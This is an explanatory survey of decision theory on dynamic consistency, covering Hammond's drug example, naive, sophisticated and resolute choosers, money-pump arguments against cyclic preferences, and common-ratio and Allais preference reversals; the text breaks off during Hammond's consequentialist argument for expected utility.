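# Sequential money pumps and tests of dynamic consistency in planning agents

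## Planning, preference change and four ways of choosing in sequence

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a simple case. A worker wants a decent retirement and plans to save for it. Each time a contribution is due, she prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence and cut back afterwards, so she keeps putting off saving. Her preference between the indulgence and the contribution reverses as the indulgence gets close, even if nothing unexpected happens.

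An agent that makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it is dynamically inconsistent. Philosophers and economists often try to show that such an agent can do badly by its own standards. They use a money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, through which the agent pays for what it could have kept for free. Whether a given series works depends on both the agent's preferences and how it chooses when it knows that more choices are coming. For example, a worker who plans to save for retirement but keeps putting it off might notice this pattern and sign up for automatic deductions from her pay. She might also make the payments herself, even though she would rather not when each one is due. Either approach would make her retirement quite different without changing her preferences.

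### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, all things considered. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition, so an agent can prefer one option to another without having compared them, as long as it would rank that option higher if it did. He also wants the description of an outcome to cover everything the agent cares about. If a person minds breaking promises, then getting home by six after breaking a promise and getting home by six without breaking one are different outcomes for her.

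A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events, with the outcome at the end of each path. By convention, squares mark the choice points and circles mark the chance events. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent could reach while following it. Lotito points out in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a plan picks out a single path through the tree when chance plays no part. When chance is involved, a plan is more like a set of instructions, such as "wait for the train, but take the bus if the train is late." Someone who takes the bus because the train is late has followed that plan.

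Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at each later choice point, the plan judged best at the start, without wanting to depart from it. An agent can change its mind after a real surprise and still be dynamically consistent. The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person would still follow his plan if all his expectations had come true, including those about his own later desires. A plan can also cover news that the agent foresees, by specifying what to do for each way a coin may land. An agent that wants to depart from that plan once the coin has landed is inconsistent, even though it has learned the result.

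### Hammond's drug example

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated preference change with a small decision tree, which Hey and Lotito (2007) describe in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*. At the first choice point, a man either takes an addictive drug or leaves it alone. If he takes it, he reaches a second choice point, where he can stop while the drug is still harmless or carry on and become an addict. At the start, his first preference is to take the drug and then stop, his second is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. By the second choice point, however, taking the drug has changed his preferences, and he prefers addiction to stopping. He knows at the start that this will happen.

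Backward induction solves a tree from its last choices to its first, using the predicted later choices to settle the earlier ones. Here it takes two steps.

1. At the second choice point the man will prefer addiction to stopping, so he will carry on. "Take it, then stop" is therefore a path he will not follow to the end, and it drops out.
2. At the first choice point, taking the drug now amounts to addiction and leaving it alone amounts to abstaining. He ranks abstaining higher, so he leaves it alone.

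One step uses the man's later ranking to predict what he will do, and the other uses his present ranking to judge the result. An agent whose preferences never change has only one ranking, so it is easy to overlook that it is used for both purposes.

The first step also rests on an assumption. It compares only stopping and addiction, the two outcomes still open at the second choice point, and ignores both the lost chance to abstain and the man's earlier intention to stop. This is separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still be reached, not on past or lost options. Gustafsson calls his version Decision-Tree Separability. Take it away and the prediction no longer follows, because a man whose old intention still counts with him might stop after all. (Decision theorists use the same word for another idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision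 Theory* explains: that the value an outcome adds to a gamble does not depend on what the gamble would have paid in other states of the world.)

### Four ways of choosing

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were its last. A naive chooser starts on the plan it now prefers without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. In a tree like Hammond's, this means using backward induction. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even where it would otherwise have chosen differently.

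Three of these have a definite result in the drug example:

| Chooser | First choice point | Second choice point | Outcome, by the starting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the drug, meaning to stop | Now prefers addiction and carries on | Addiction (worst) |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the addiction and abstains | Never gets there | Never takes it (second best) |
| Resolute | Takes the drug, resolved to stop | Prefers addiction but stops | Takes it, then stops (best) |

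The tree does not determine what a myopic chooser would do, because taking the drug is only the first part of an outcome. If a single dose looks pleasant on its own, he takes it and then makes the same choices as the naive chooser.

The naive man acts on his own preference at every point and still finishes with the outcome he first ranked last. The sophisticated man avoids that, but gives up his favourite outcome because he cannot count on himself to stop. Both verdicts depend on the starting ranking. At the second choice point, the naive man is getting just what he then wants, which is one reason it is hard to say flatly that he has failed.

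Lotito says that sophisticated and resolute choosers both avoid violating dynamic consistency, since each does what he set out to do. Under the stricter definition above, neither is dynamically consistent, because the sophisticated chooser has dropped the plan he judged best and the resolute chooser carries it out while wanting to do otherwise. The inconsistency is in the preferences, so Hey and Lotito treat naivety, sophistication and resoluteness as three responses to it.

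Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens has the same structure. Ulysses would most like to hear the Sirens unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to get home after the indignity of having the crew tie him to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. A naive Ulysses sails unbound and ends up staying on the island, while a sophisticated one has the crew tie him up. Being tied up is a commitment, an action that removes or penalises a later option so that the agent will keep to a plan. Hammond's drug taker has no way to commit and can only stay away from the drug.

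The literature is less settled on a resolute Ulysses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, because the song changes his attitudes. Yet the drug changes the addict's attitudes in much the same way, and Lotito applies resolute choice to him without that reservation. Hammond considered only the other two responses. The resolute row of the table is a later addition, taken from work on choice under risk, and it warrants more caution than the rest, even setting aside the dispute over whether it is ever rational to act on a plan against one's present preference.

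### Where the ideas and their names come from

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. Strotz's article in the 1955–56 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies* dealt with preferences that change. He imagined a consumer spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time, and concluded that the consumer will generally not stick to the plan that is best today unless he discounts the future at a constant rate. A consumer who fails to see this typically becomes what Strotz called a "spendthrift". One who does see it can restrict his later choices in advance, or look for the best plan among those he will actually follow.

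Strotz thought that people routinely restrict their own future choices. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, lists some of his examples, such as Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return and academics who take their nine months' salary in twelve instalments. Hammond's 1976 paper, *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*, separated the problem from the theory of consumption and reduced it to a preference that reverses between one choice point and the next. Hammond also renamed Strotz's "consistent planning" sophisticated choice. Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, where, according to Lotito, he developed it for agents who face risk. Mark Machina had proposed a similar solution in a different formalism the year before.

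Strotz and Hammond both used "myopic" for the chooser defined above as naive, and many later authors have followed them. Hey and Lotito write "myopic (naïve)", as though the words were synonyms. Lotito's own description combines the two ideas, since her myopic agent treats each choice as unconnected with his later ones but also picks whole strategies that look good from his current position.

Gustafsson distinguishes myopic from naive choice, and the example of buying a train ticket shows why he is right to. A myopic chooser makes no plan and treats the purchase as the last choice she will ever make. She does not buy the ticket, because she would only be exchanging money for a piece of paper. A naive chooser buys it because the trip is part of her favourite plan, but may abandon that plan and stay at home when the day comes. From here on, this report uses "myopic" only in this narrower sense.

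### Cycles at one time and reversals between times

The preferences that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had in mind are inconsistent in a different way from the addict's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Jay, a job-seeker. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the extra pay is too small to make up for the duller work. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large enough to make up for it. He holds all three preferences at once and they never change, so the inconsistency is static. The original money pump exploits it by charging such an agent a small fee for each trade around the cycle.

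The drug taker is the reverse case. At the start his ranking is perfectly orderly, and so is his preference at the second choice point. Someone who questioned him at either moment, however thoroughly, would find nothing amiss. His inconsistency is dynamic: it lies between the two times. (An agent may also reverse a preference on learning how a chance event came out, without any change in its basic tastes, if it violates expected utility theory, the standard theory on which agents rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of their utilities.)

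The addict has a best plan but later will not want to follow it, whereas Jay, offered all three jobs together, has no best option, since for each job there is another he prefers. Gustafsson observes that the usual rule, to choose an option to which no other is preferred, excludes every option for such an agent. A naive chooser with circular preferences therefore needs a further rule before he can choose a plan. The definition of dynamic consistency also hardly applies here, because it starts from the plan judged best.

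Cyclic preferences are also easy to confuse with a change in preferences. Suppose a person picks job A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. The person may have stable cyclic preferences like Jay's, or may have ranked the jobs A, B, C until Tuesday night and C, A, B from Wednesday morning. The three choices are consistent with both explanations. Asking about all three pairs on the same day, and then again on another, would be more likely to tell them apart.

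### Why behaviour tests two things together

Inferring an agent's way of choosing from its actions is similarly difficult. An observer of the man in Hammond's tree might see his actions but not his rankings. If the man never takes the drug, he may be a sophisticated chooser who foresaw his addiction, or he may just dislike the drug and have ranked abstaining first all along. If he takes it and stops, he may be resolute, or the drug may never have changed his ranking, in which case naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers would all have acted as he did. If he becomes an addict, he may be naive, or he may have ranked addiction first from the start.

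So each path through the tree fits more than one pairing of preferences with a way of choosing, and an observation can rule out only a pairing. If a man is known to have Hammond's rankings and to foresee the change in them, then he is not a sophisticated chooser if he takes the drug. If his rankings are unknown, taking the drug doesn't show how he chooses. Nor is a record of what someone did enough to show that they were inconsistent. Lotito mentions a later and weaker notion of consistency in Hammond's work that every path through a tree satisfies, since any path carries out some plan.

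An agent's tastes can also change without her choices showing it. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei study consumers of a single commodity whose tastes change over time. They give two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to lead to the same plan, and for a utility function with no change of taste to represent that plan. Such a consumer never revises her plan, so an observer could not tell whether she chooses naively or in a sophisticated way, or that her tastes are changing.

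Hey and Lotito ran into the problem when designing an experiment with gambles. People who obey expected utility theory behave the same way whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute, so only people who violate it can reveal their type, and a particular set of decision trees may not identify them. Answers are also noisy, since subjects asked the same question on two occasions give different answers roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time. To help with both problems, Hey and Lotito used three sets of four trees, alike in structure but with different payoffs and probabilities, and allowed explicitly for noise in their analysis. Subjects also bid for each tree, so the experimenters saw how much each person valued it as well as what they chose in it.

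In Hammond's example, a bid can help distinguish naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers. Before the first choice, a naive man and a resolute man should both value the tree as highly as taking the drug and stopping, since each expects that outcome. A sophisticated man should value it only as highly as abstaining. If the bids are honest and the rankings are as Hammond supposed, the bid distinguishes the sophisticated man from the other two, and their choices at the second choice point distinguish them from each other.

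Even this leaves one ambiguity. A man who stops as planned may be resolute, acting against his preference at that moment. Or he may care about keeping to his plans, in which case he ranks "stopping as I said I would" above addiction and is doing what he prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory favours the second description, on the ground that a concern for honouring commitments belongs among the agent's preferences. The two men would make the same bid and the same choices, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what each says he wants at the second choice point.

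## Money pumps for cyclic preferences

Jay, a job-seeker, prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A. His preferences stay fixed, so if he loses money with one way of choosing but not with another, a change in preferences can't be the reason. Suppose he has an offer of job A, and a recruiter can swap it for either of the others. The recruiter wants Jay to pay $25 and still end up with job A, which he could have kept for free.

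That result, A−, is a souring of A, which means the same option made slightly worse in a respect Jay cares about. The fee has to be small enough that he still prefers A− to B. He must also prefer C to A−, as he presumably does if he prefers C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a small enough fee always exists, because anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. Without that assumption, Jay could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of getting the coin instead.

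Cyclic preferences can arise in ordinary ways. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. Rabinowicz's 2000 chapter *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible harm, so one more always seems better. Yet enough crossings ruin the lawn, and having no crossings seems better than that.

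### The standard pump

The recruiter first offers to swap A for C. If Jay accepts, the recruiter offers to swap C for B, and if he accepts again, to swap B for A at a fee of $25. If Jay refuses any offer, the offers end and he keeps the job he has at that point. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes a similar 1955 example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, in which a department head lets a man move between three academic posts and charges him $25 for each move. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) uses only one fee, since one is enough to make the point.

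If Jay is myopic, he considers each swap on its own. He prefers C to A, B to C and A− to B, so he accepts all three swaps and ends up back in his original job, $25 poorer.

A naive Jay has to pick a plan first, and the usual rule for picking one excludes every option in a cycle. Gustafsson therefore gives him a more lenient rule, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option only if Jay prefers another available option both to it and to everything he likes less than it. This rule excludes A−, because he prefers A both to A− and to B, the only job he likes less than A−. The other three options pass, so a naive Jay may set out for any of them. If he sets out to keep A, he refuses the first swap and loses nothing. If he sets out for B, he gets it after two swaps, but then he compares only B and A−, and pays to swap again. A naive chooser can therefore be pumped, but won't always be.

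A sophisticated Jay works back from the last offer.

1. If he held B, he would pay the $25, since he prefers A− to B.
2. If he held C, swapping it for B would therefore really get him A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse.
3. Swapping A for C would therefore leave him with C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

The agent makes one swap, stops at C and loses nothing. Rabinowicz also considers an agent who prefers A− to C. That agent would foresee that the first swap leads to A−, so he would refuse it and keep A. The same reasoning applies to any pump that ends when the agent refuses a swap. A sophisticated chooser knows where the first swap leads and makes it only if he prefers that outcome to what he already has.

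If Jay is resolute and can settle on a plan for A, B or C, he carries it out and pays nothing. But if he has planned on B, he must turn down A− even though he prefers it to B. This leaves open whether turning it down is rational.

### Why the agent must know the offers in advance

The department head in the 1955 story surprises his victim with each offer. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who foresaw the later offers could refuse to go on. Rabinowicz agrees and concludes more generally that a pump counts against an agent only if the agent knows at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson likewise requires the agent to know the whole decision tree before the first choice.

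That requirement makes the standard pump much less convincing. Once Jay knows the tree, he pays only if he is myopic and ignores what he knows about the later offers, or if he is naive and settles on an unlucky plan. A defender of cyclic preferences can then blame the loss on how Jay chooses rather than on his preferences. To answer this, a critic needs a pump that also works on someone who thinks ahead.

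### An exploiter who repeats his offers

In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even against an agent with foresight. Two years earlier he had argued, as Edward McClennen had in 1990, that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. In the new pump, the recruiter makes exactly three offers, and if Jay refuses one, the recruiter makes the same offer again at the next stage. What Jay ends up with now depends only on how many swaps he accepts. He has A if he accepts none, C if he accepts one, B if he accepts two and A− if he accepts all three.

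At the last stage he accepts whatever the recruiter offers, since every swap is to something he prefers. At the middle stage, if he has already accepted one swap, accepting another leads to three swaps in total and A−, while refusing leads to two and B, so he accepts. If he has accepted none so far, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so again he accepts. At the start, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts, makes all three swaps, and pays.

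Refusing a swap no longer gets Jay out of the pump. It only leaves him one swap short of where he would otherwise end up, and he always prefers the extra swap. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the total fees are too small to change the agent's preferences. A myopic Jay also pays, and a naive one may. Only a resolute chooser can still hold A at the end, because the others all accept the last offer.

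Critics of backward induction had found a weakness in this argument before this pump existed. Using backward induction to work out what Jay should do first requires assuming that he would choose rationally at every later point, even points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. But if he had just chosen irrationally, he would have some reason to doubt that he would choose rationally next time.

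Gustafsson gives an example where this matters. Suppose Jay expects that if he accepted the first swap, he would blunder by refusing the other two and end up with C. He also expects that if he refused it, he would choose sensibly from then on and end up with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses, and the recruiter gets nothing. The forecast supports itself because it makes accepting the first swap irrational. The blunders would therefore come only after an irrational move, where nobody is entitled to assume that Jay would choose well.

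Rabinowicz answered in 2000 that in so short a tree the agent could attribute a wrong move to an isolated mistake. Dougherty replies in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this works only for agents who are firmly convinced of their own rationality. A less confident agent might stop trusting its own rationality after one mistake, and even a fairly confident one might find two in a row too unlikely to be a coincidence.

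### The upfront pump

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, described a tree that avoids this assumption. The agent starts with A and can move to B, then to C, and finally to A with a little extra money, but any refusal ends the series. A sophisticated chooser refuses the first move and keeps A, so he forgoes the extra money but loses nothing he already had.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz turned the forgone gain into a payment. In their upfront pump, the recruiter first asks Jay to pay $25 to keep job A and hear no more offers. If Jay declines, the recruiter offers to swap A for B, and if he declines that, to swap A for C. If he declines all three offers, he keeps A for free. Accepting any offer ends the series, whereas in the standard pump a refusal ends it.

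A sophisticated Jay again reasons backward from the last choice. If he were offered C in place of A, he would take it. So when the recruiter offers B, he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. When the recruiter asks for the fee, he is therefore choosing between A− and B, so he pays the $25.

A myopic Jay sees only a request to pay for the job he already has, so he refuses. He then refuses B, because he prefers A, and accepts C, because he prefers it to A. He ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with and has paid nothing, so in this tree he does better by not thinking ahead.

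A naive Jay also refuses to pay the fee, since A− is the one outcome his rule excludes. After that he may take B or wait. If he waits, he ends up with C even if he meant to keep A, because he prefers C at the last offer. If he takes B, he has a job he likes less than A, but he has not paid for something he could have kept. A resolute Jay can plan to decline every offer and carry out that plan.

The table gives the final result for each way of choosing, assuming the naive and resolute choosers pick their plans by the uncovered-choice rule.

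| Chooser | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays, ends with A− | Pays, ends with A− | Pays nothing, ends with C |
| Naive | Pays nothing and ends with A or C, or pays and ends with A− | Pays nothing and ends with B or C, or pays and ends with A− | Pays nothing, ends with B or C |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing, ends with C | Pays, ends with A− | Pays, ends with A− |
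| Resolute | Pays nothing, ends as planned | Pays nothing, ends as planned | Pays nothing, ends as planned |

The standard and upfront pumps take money from opposite types of agent. An agent that loses no money in one may still have cyclic preferences, and may lose money in the other.

The sum can also be very large. Suppose a one-cent difference in price never changes Jay's preference between neighbouring jobs in the cycle. The recruiter can open by asking $1,000,000.02 to leave him with A. If Jay declines, the recruiter offers B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, then A again, and so on down to C for one cent. Working backwards, Jay prefers each offer to the cheaper outcome that would follow if he declined. He therefore accepts the first offer in a tree of just over a hundred million. For longer cycles, the recruiter asks for a fee to keep the first option and then offers the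 others one by one.

### Why the upfront pump needs less trust

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a tree "BI-terminating" if, at every choice point, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the series. The upfront pump is BI-terminating, unlike the pump with repeated offers, so it requires much weaker assumptions about Jay. He has to be rational, and to trust his own rationality, only at choice points he can reach without making an irrational move. The proof works by contradiction.

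1. Suppose that Jay could rationally decline the fee and then rationally decline B. He would still be rational when the recruiter offered C, and would take it. But he would foresee this when offered B, and he prefers B to C. Declining B would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose instead only that he could rationally decline the fee. By the first step, he would then take B. But he would foresee this too, and he prefers A− to B, so declining the fee would be irrational.

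Refusing to pay is therefore irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that Jay still has a rational move, because he may well expect to take B if he declines, and with that expectation paying is the rational choice.

The same method fails for repeated offers. If refusing the first swap is rational, it leads to B. Deriving a contradiction requires showing that accepting leads to A−, which Jay prefers to B. But accepting might be irrational, and Jay might then make another mistake and end up with C, as in the self-supporting forecast.

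### A pump that uses dominance

Dougherty avoids backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry in return for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He makes all three offers whatever she does.

Her three decisions can combine in eight ways. Dougherty sorts these into four pairs that differ only in whether she accepts the first trade, and in every pair she prefers to accept. If she is going to make the other two trades, for example, accepting the first leaves her with one pint of each flavour, while refusing it leaves her with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and more money. She prefers the pint of strawberry to the extra pint of vanilla and the money. The same goes for the other trades, so she accepts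 all three and ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money. She doesn't need to predict her own choices, because accepting is better whatever she does later.

The argument works only if her preference between flavours does not depend on how much ice cream she already has. Dougherty concedes that it fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but stop being cyclic once she has two. It also does not cover goods that people cannot hold in units, such as Jay's jobs.

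The dominance argument also requires that her choices not cause one another. If accepting the first trade would make her accept the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse the rest, she should compare making all three trades with making none, and refuse the first. Dougherty thinks it is enough that her choices don't affect her later preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because an early choice could damage her later rationality, and she might then perversely refuse a trade just because she prefers it. The argument therefore still needs an assumption about how she will choose later, though a different one from that used in backward induction. Dougherty regards his argument and Rabinowicz's as complementary.

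### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that an agent with cyclic preferences could protect himself by self-regulation. Under this rule, Jay avoids, where he can, any step that might rationally lead to an outcome he would not have chosen from the full menu. In the upfront pump, he would never choose A− from a menu that also contained A, B and C, so he refuses to pay the fee, even if backward induction recommends paying it.

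Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction also applies to self-regulators. Jay still prefers A− to B and still expects to take B if he declines. Ahmed answers that self-regulators escape exploitation even if the proof shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because his question is whether cyclic preferences are rational. That is fair, but it changes the objection to Jay. If he self-regulates, he loses no money here but passes up an outcome he prefers to the one he gets.

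Gustafsson therefore looks for a tree in which self-regulators do pay. He considers a pump by John Cantwell that starts with a choice among three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A, where B− and C− are B and C minus a small fee. Whichever pair Jay picks, he then takes the job with the fee, though he could have had the same job free by picking another pair. But if Jay started with A, he may leave with C−, which he prefers to A. The recruiter has then had to supply a different job, and Jay has paid for that job rather than for the one he already had.

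Gustafsson's own tree uses a gamble in which a die roll gives Jay one of the three jobs. Before the roll, the recruiter offers to take $25 from Jay and leave the gamble otherwise unchanged. If Jay declines, then after the roll the recruiter offers to swap the job he has won for the one he prefers to it, for $50. Jay's preferences are strong enough that he would accept any of these swaps.

| Roll | Refuse everything | Pay before the roll | Decline, then swap |
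|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A minus $25 | C minus $50 |
| 3 or 4 | B | B minus $25 | A minus $50 |
| 5 or 6 | C | C minus $25 | B minus $50 |

Jay knows that he will swap after the roll, so he cannot expect to refuse every offer. The other two plans both give him each job with a probability of one third, at a cost of $25 or $50. He would choose neither if every option were available, because he prefers the gamble with no fee. Self-regulation forbids such outcomes only when he can avoid them. He cannot avoid them here, so he pays the $25.

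This pump assumes that Jay prefers a gamble that offers the same jobs at the same odds for a smaller fee. That assumption seems hard to deny, but it conflicts with his cyclic preferences, because on every roll he prefers the job in the last column to the one in the first, even after paying $50. Gustafsson points out this conflict in a footnote and treats it as a further argument against the cycle. A defender of cycles could reject the assumption and compare the gambles roll by roll, but would then have to prefer paying a larger fee for the same jobs at the same odds.

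### Offers without end

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because people without cyclic preferences can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose an exploiter offers a dollar, then another, and so on without end, to someone who simply prefers more money to less. She may stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Each acceptance seems to improve her position, yet accepting them all costs her money. If that made her preferences irrational, almost everyone's preferences would be irrational.

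*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that foresight protects her. Ordinary backward induction cannot start here because the tree has no last choice, so the book uses a proof by contradiction. Suppose that rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would foresee accepting all the others and ending up with a loss, so she would do better to refuse. Rationality therefore cannot require her to accept them all. To show that rationality does not even permit this, Gustafsson needs a more cautious rule, which forbids an option if one of its rationally allowed outcomes is worse than every rationally allowed outcome of the alternative.

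Neither argument shows when she should stop. She cannot adopt a rule of taking the first way out, because the exploiter could begin by asking for a slightly smaller fee to leave her alone, and she would pay it. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is that she should act on a reason she would still find compelling at the later choices it leads her to. He thinks this favours refusing the fee and then walking away with what she started with, since any particular number of dollars at which to stop would be arbitrary.

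This answer limits what can count as a money pump. Whatever she does, she misses a sure gain, since she could always have taken one more dollar before stopping. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain cannot in itself be a mark of irrationality, and that money-pump arguments should rely only on exploitation. Rabinowicz's 2001 tree therefore cannot be used as a money pump, because its agent only misses a bonus. Jay cannot use infinite trees as an excuse either, because the upfront pump takes his money in three offers even though he thinks ahead.

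### From exploitation to irrationality

A sophisticated Jay makes no mistake when he pays the upfront fee. He knows that he would later take B if he declined, so he cannot make sure of A. Some critics conclude that he did not pay for anything he could have kept. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given Jay's preferences, but he blames those preferences because they prevent Jay from counting on himself to turn down the later offers. Changing them partway through would not defend the cycle, since Jay would then escape the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences.

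Gustafsson also holds that if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It therefore does not matter that few people will ever meet such a recruiter, and the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are costly in ordinary life.

Rabinowicz, who built the first money pump that works on agents with foresight, doubted that it showed cyclic preferences to be irrational. He compares the agent to a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while her husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can let her swap A for C, let him swap C for B, and then charge her to get A back. The couple lose money, though neither has cyclic preferences and each swap is reasonable for the person who makes it. Rabinowicz thinks a person's choices at different times may be related in a similar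 way, so a loss over time need not mean that any one choice was irrational. The comparison is imperfect, as he recognises, because the couple disagree with each other, whereas Jay has the same preferences at every stage and knows it.

If the fault lies in the preferences, the argument might not need a sequence of offers. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a version in which Jay chooses once from A, B and C and, whatever he picks, prefers another option. Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. Jay might be content with A from the full menu, even though he would choose C over A if they were the only two. Levy concludes that neither version works. Against the sequential version, however, he relies on the escapes that Schick and McClennen proposed, and the pump with repeated offers blocks Schick's. That pump also avoids Levy's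 objection to the single choice because, as Rabinowicz notes, the agent chooses between only two options at a time.

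## Preference reversals under risk and ambiguity

An agent can lose money by accepting a series of offers even if its preferences contain no cycle. This can happen whenever its preference between two gambles reverses after a chance event resolves.

Hey and Lotito built their experiment around the example of a woman who prefers £30 for sure to an 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. Both preferences are easy to understand. She accepts a lower expected payoff when she can be certain of winning, and goes for the larger prize when she will probably win nothing either way.

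Expected utility theory allows either preference but not both. Let u be the utility of a prize, with u(£0) = 0. Preferring the sure £30 means that u(£30) > 0.8 × u(£50). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(£30) > 0.2 × u(£50), so she should also prefer the 25% chance of £30. Economists call her pattern the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink in the same ratio. It violates the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after mixing each, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Here the third gamble is a certainty of winning nothing, which makes up 75% of each mixture.

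### The common-ratio tree

These gambles can also be arranged in a sequence. At the first choice point, the woman can exit with a 25% chance of £30 improved by £1. The improvement is small enough that she still prefers a 20% chance of £50. If she goes on instead, she has a 75% chance of getting nothing, in which case the tree ends. Otherwise she reaches a second choice point, where she picks either £30 for sure or an 80% chance of £50.

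At the start, going on and then gambling gives her a 20% chance of £50 (25% of 80%), and going on and then taking the £30 gives her a 25% chance of £30. So she ranks going on and gambling first, the exit second, and going on and taking the £30 last. But if she gets through the draw, she will prefer the sure £30.

| Chooser | First choice point | After getting through the draw | Gamble, as seen from the start |
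|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on, meaning to gamble | Takes the £30 | 25% chance of £30 (worst) |
| Sophisticated | Takes the exit | Never gets there | 25% chance of £30, improved by £1 (second best) |
| Resolute | Goes on, resolved to gamble | Gambles, though she prefers the £30 | 20% chance of £50 (best) |

The naive chooser ends up with a dominated gamble, because the exit offered her the same gamble plus £1. If she had started with the exit's gamble, the tree would be a money pump, since she would have given up the £1 for nothing. As in the drug example, a myopic chooser's first move is undetermined, because continuing is not yet a gamble she can rank.

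Unlike Hammond's drug taker, this woman has the same tastes throughout. The only event between the two choice points is a draw whose odds she knew, and she had already planned what to do if she got through it.

### The Allais pattern

Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of independence in 1953. In a common dollar version, people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

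A draw from 100 tickets shows why this pattern produces a reversal. Eighty-nine of the tickets pay $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whatever the person chooses. In both problems, the other eleven lead to the same choice between $1 million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If someone who draws one of the eleven ignores what the other tickets would have paid, she will choose the same way in both problems. She will therefore depart from the plan she preferred in one of them, though the pattern does not determine which one.

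Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of subjective expected utility, found that he shared Allais's preferences and decided they were a mistake. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes his comparison to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems barely different. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

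### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Savage's comparison is only an analogy. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) tried to derive the independence axiom from principles about how to act in decision trees. He restated the argument in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). The argument places three conditions on a rule that names at least one acceptable move at every choice point.

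- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule covers every finite decision tree that anyone could construct from the consequences in question.
- **Consistency in subtrees:** the rule names the same moves at a choice point whether that point comes late in a large tree or begins a tree of its own.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same gambles achievable, the rule selects the same gambles in both, however different their shapes.

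The common-ratio preferences cannot meet all three.

1. Consider a tree with a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £50, and nothing otherwise. The woman would take the £30 if that choice stood alone, so by consistency she takes it here. Her gamble is therefore a 25% chance of £30.
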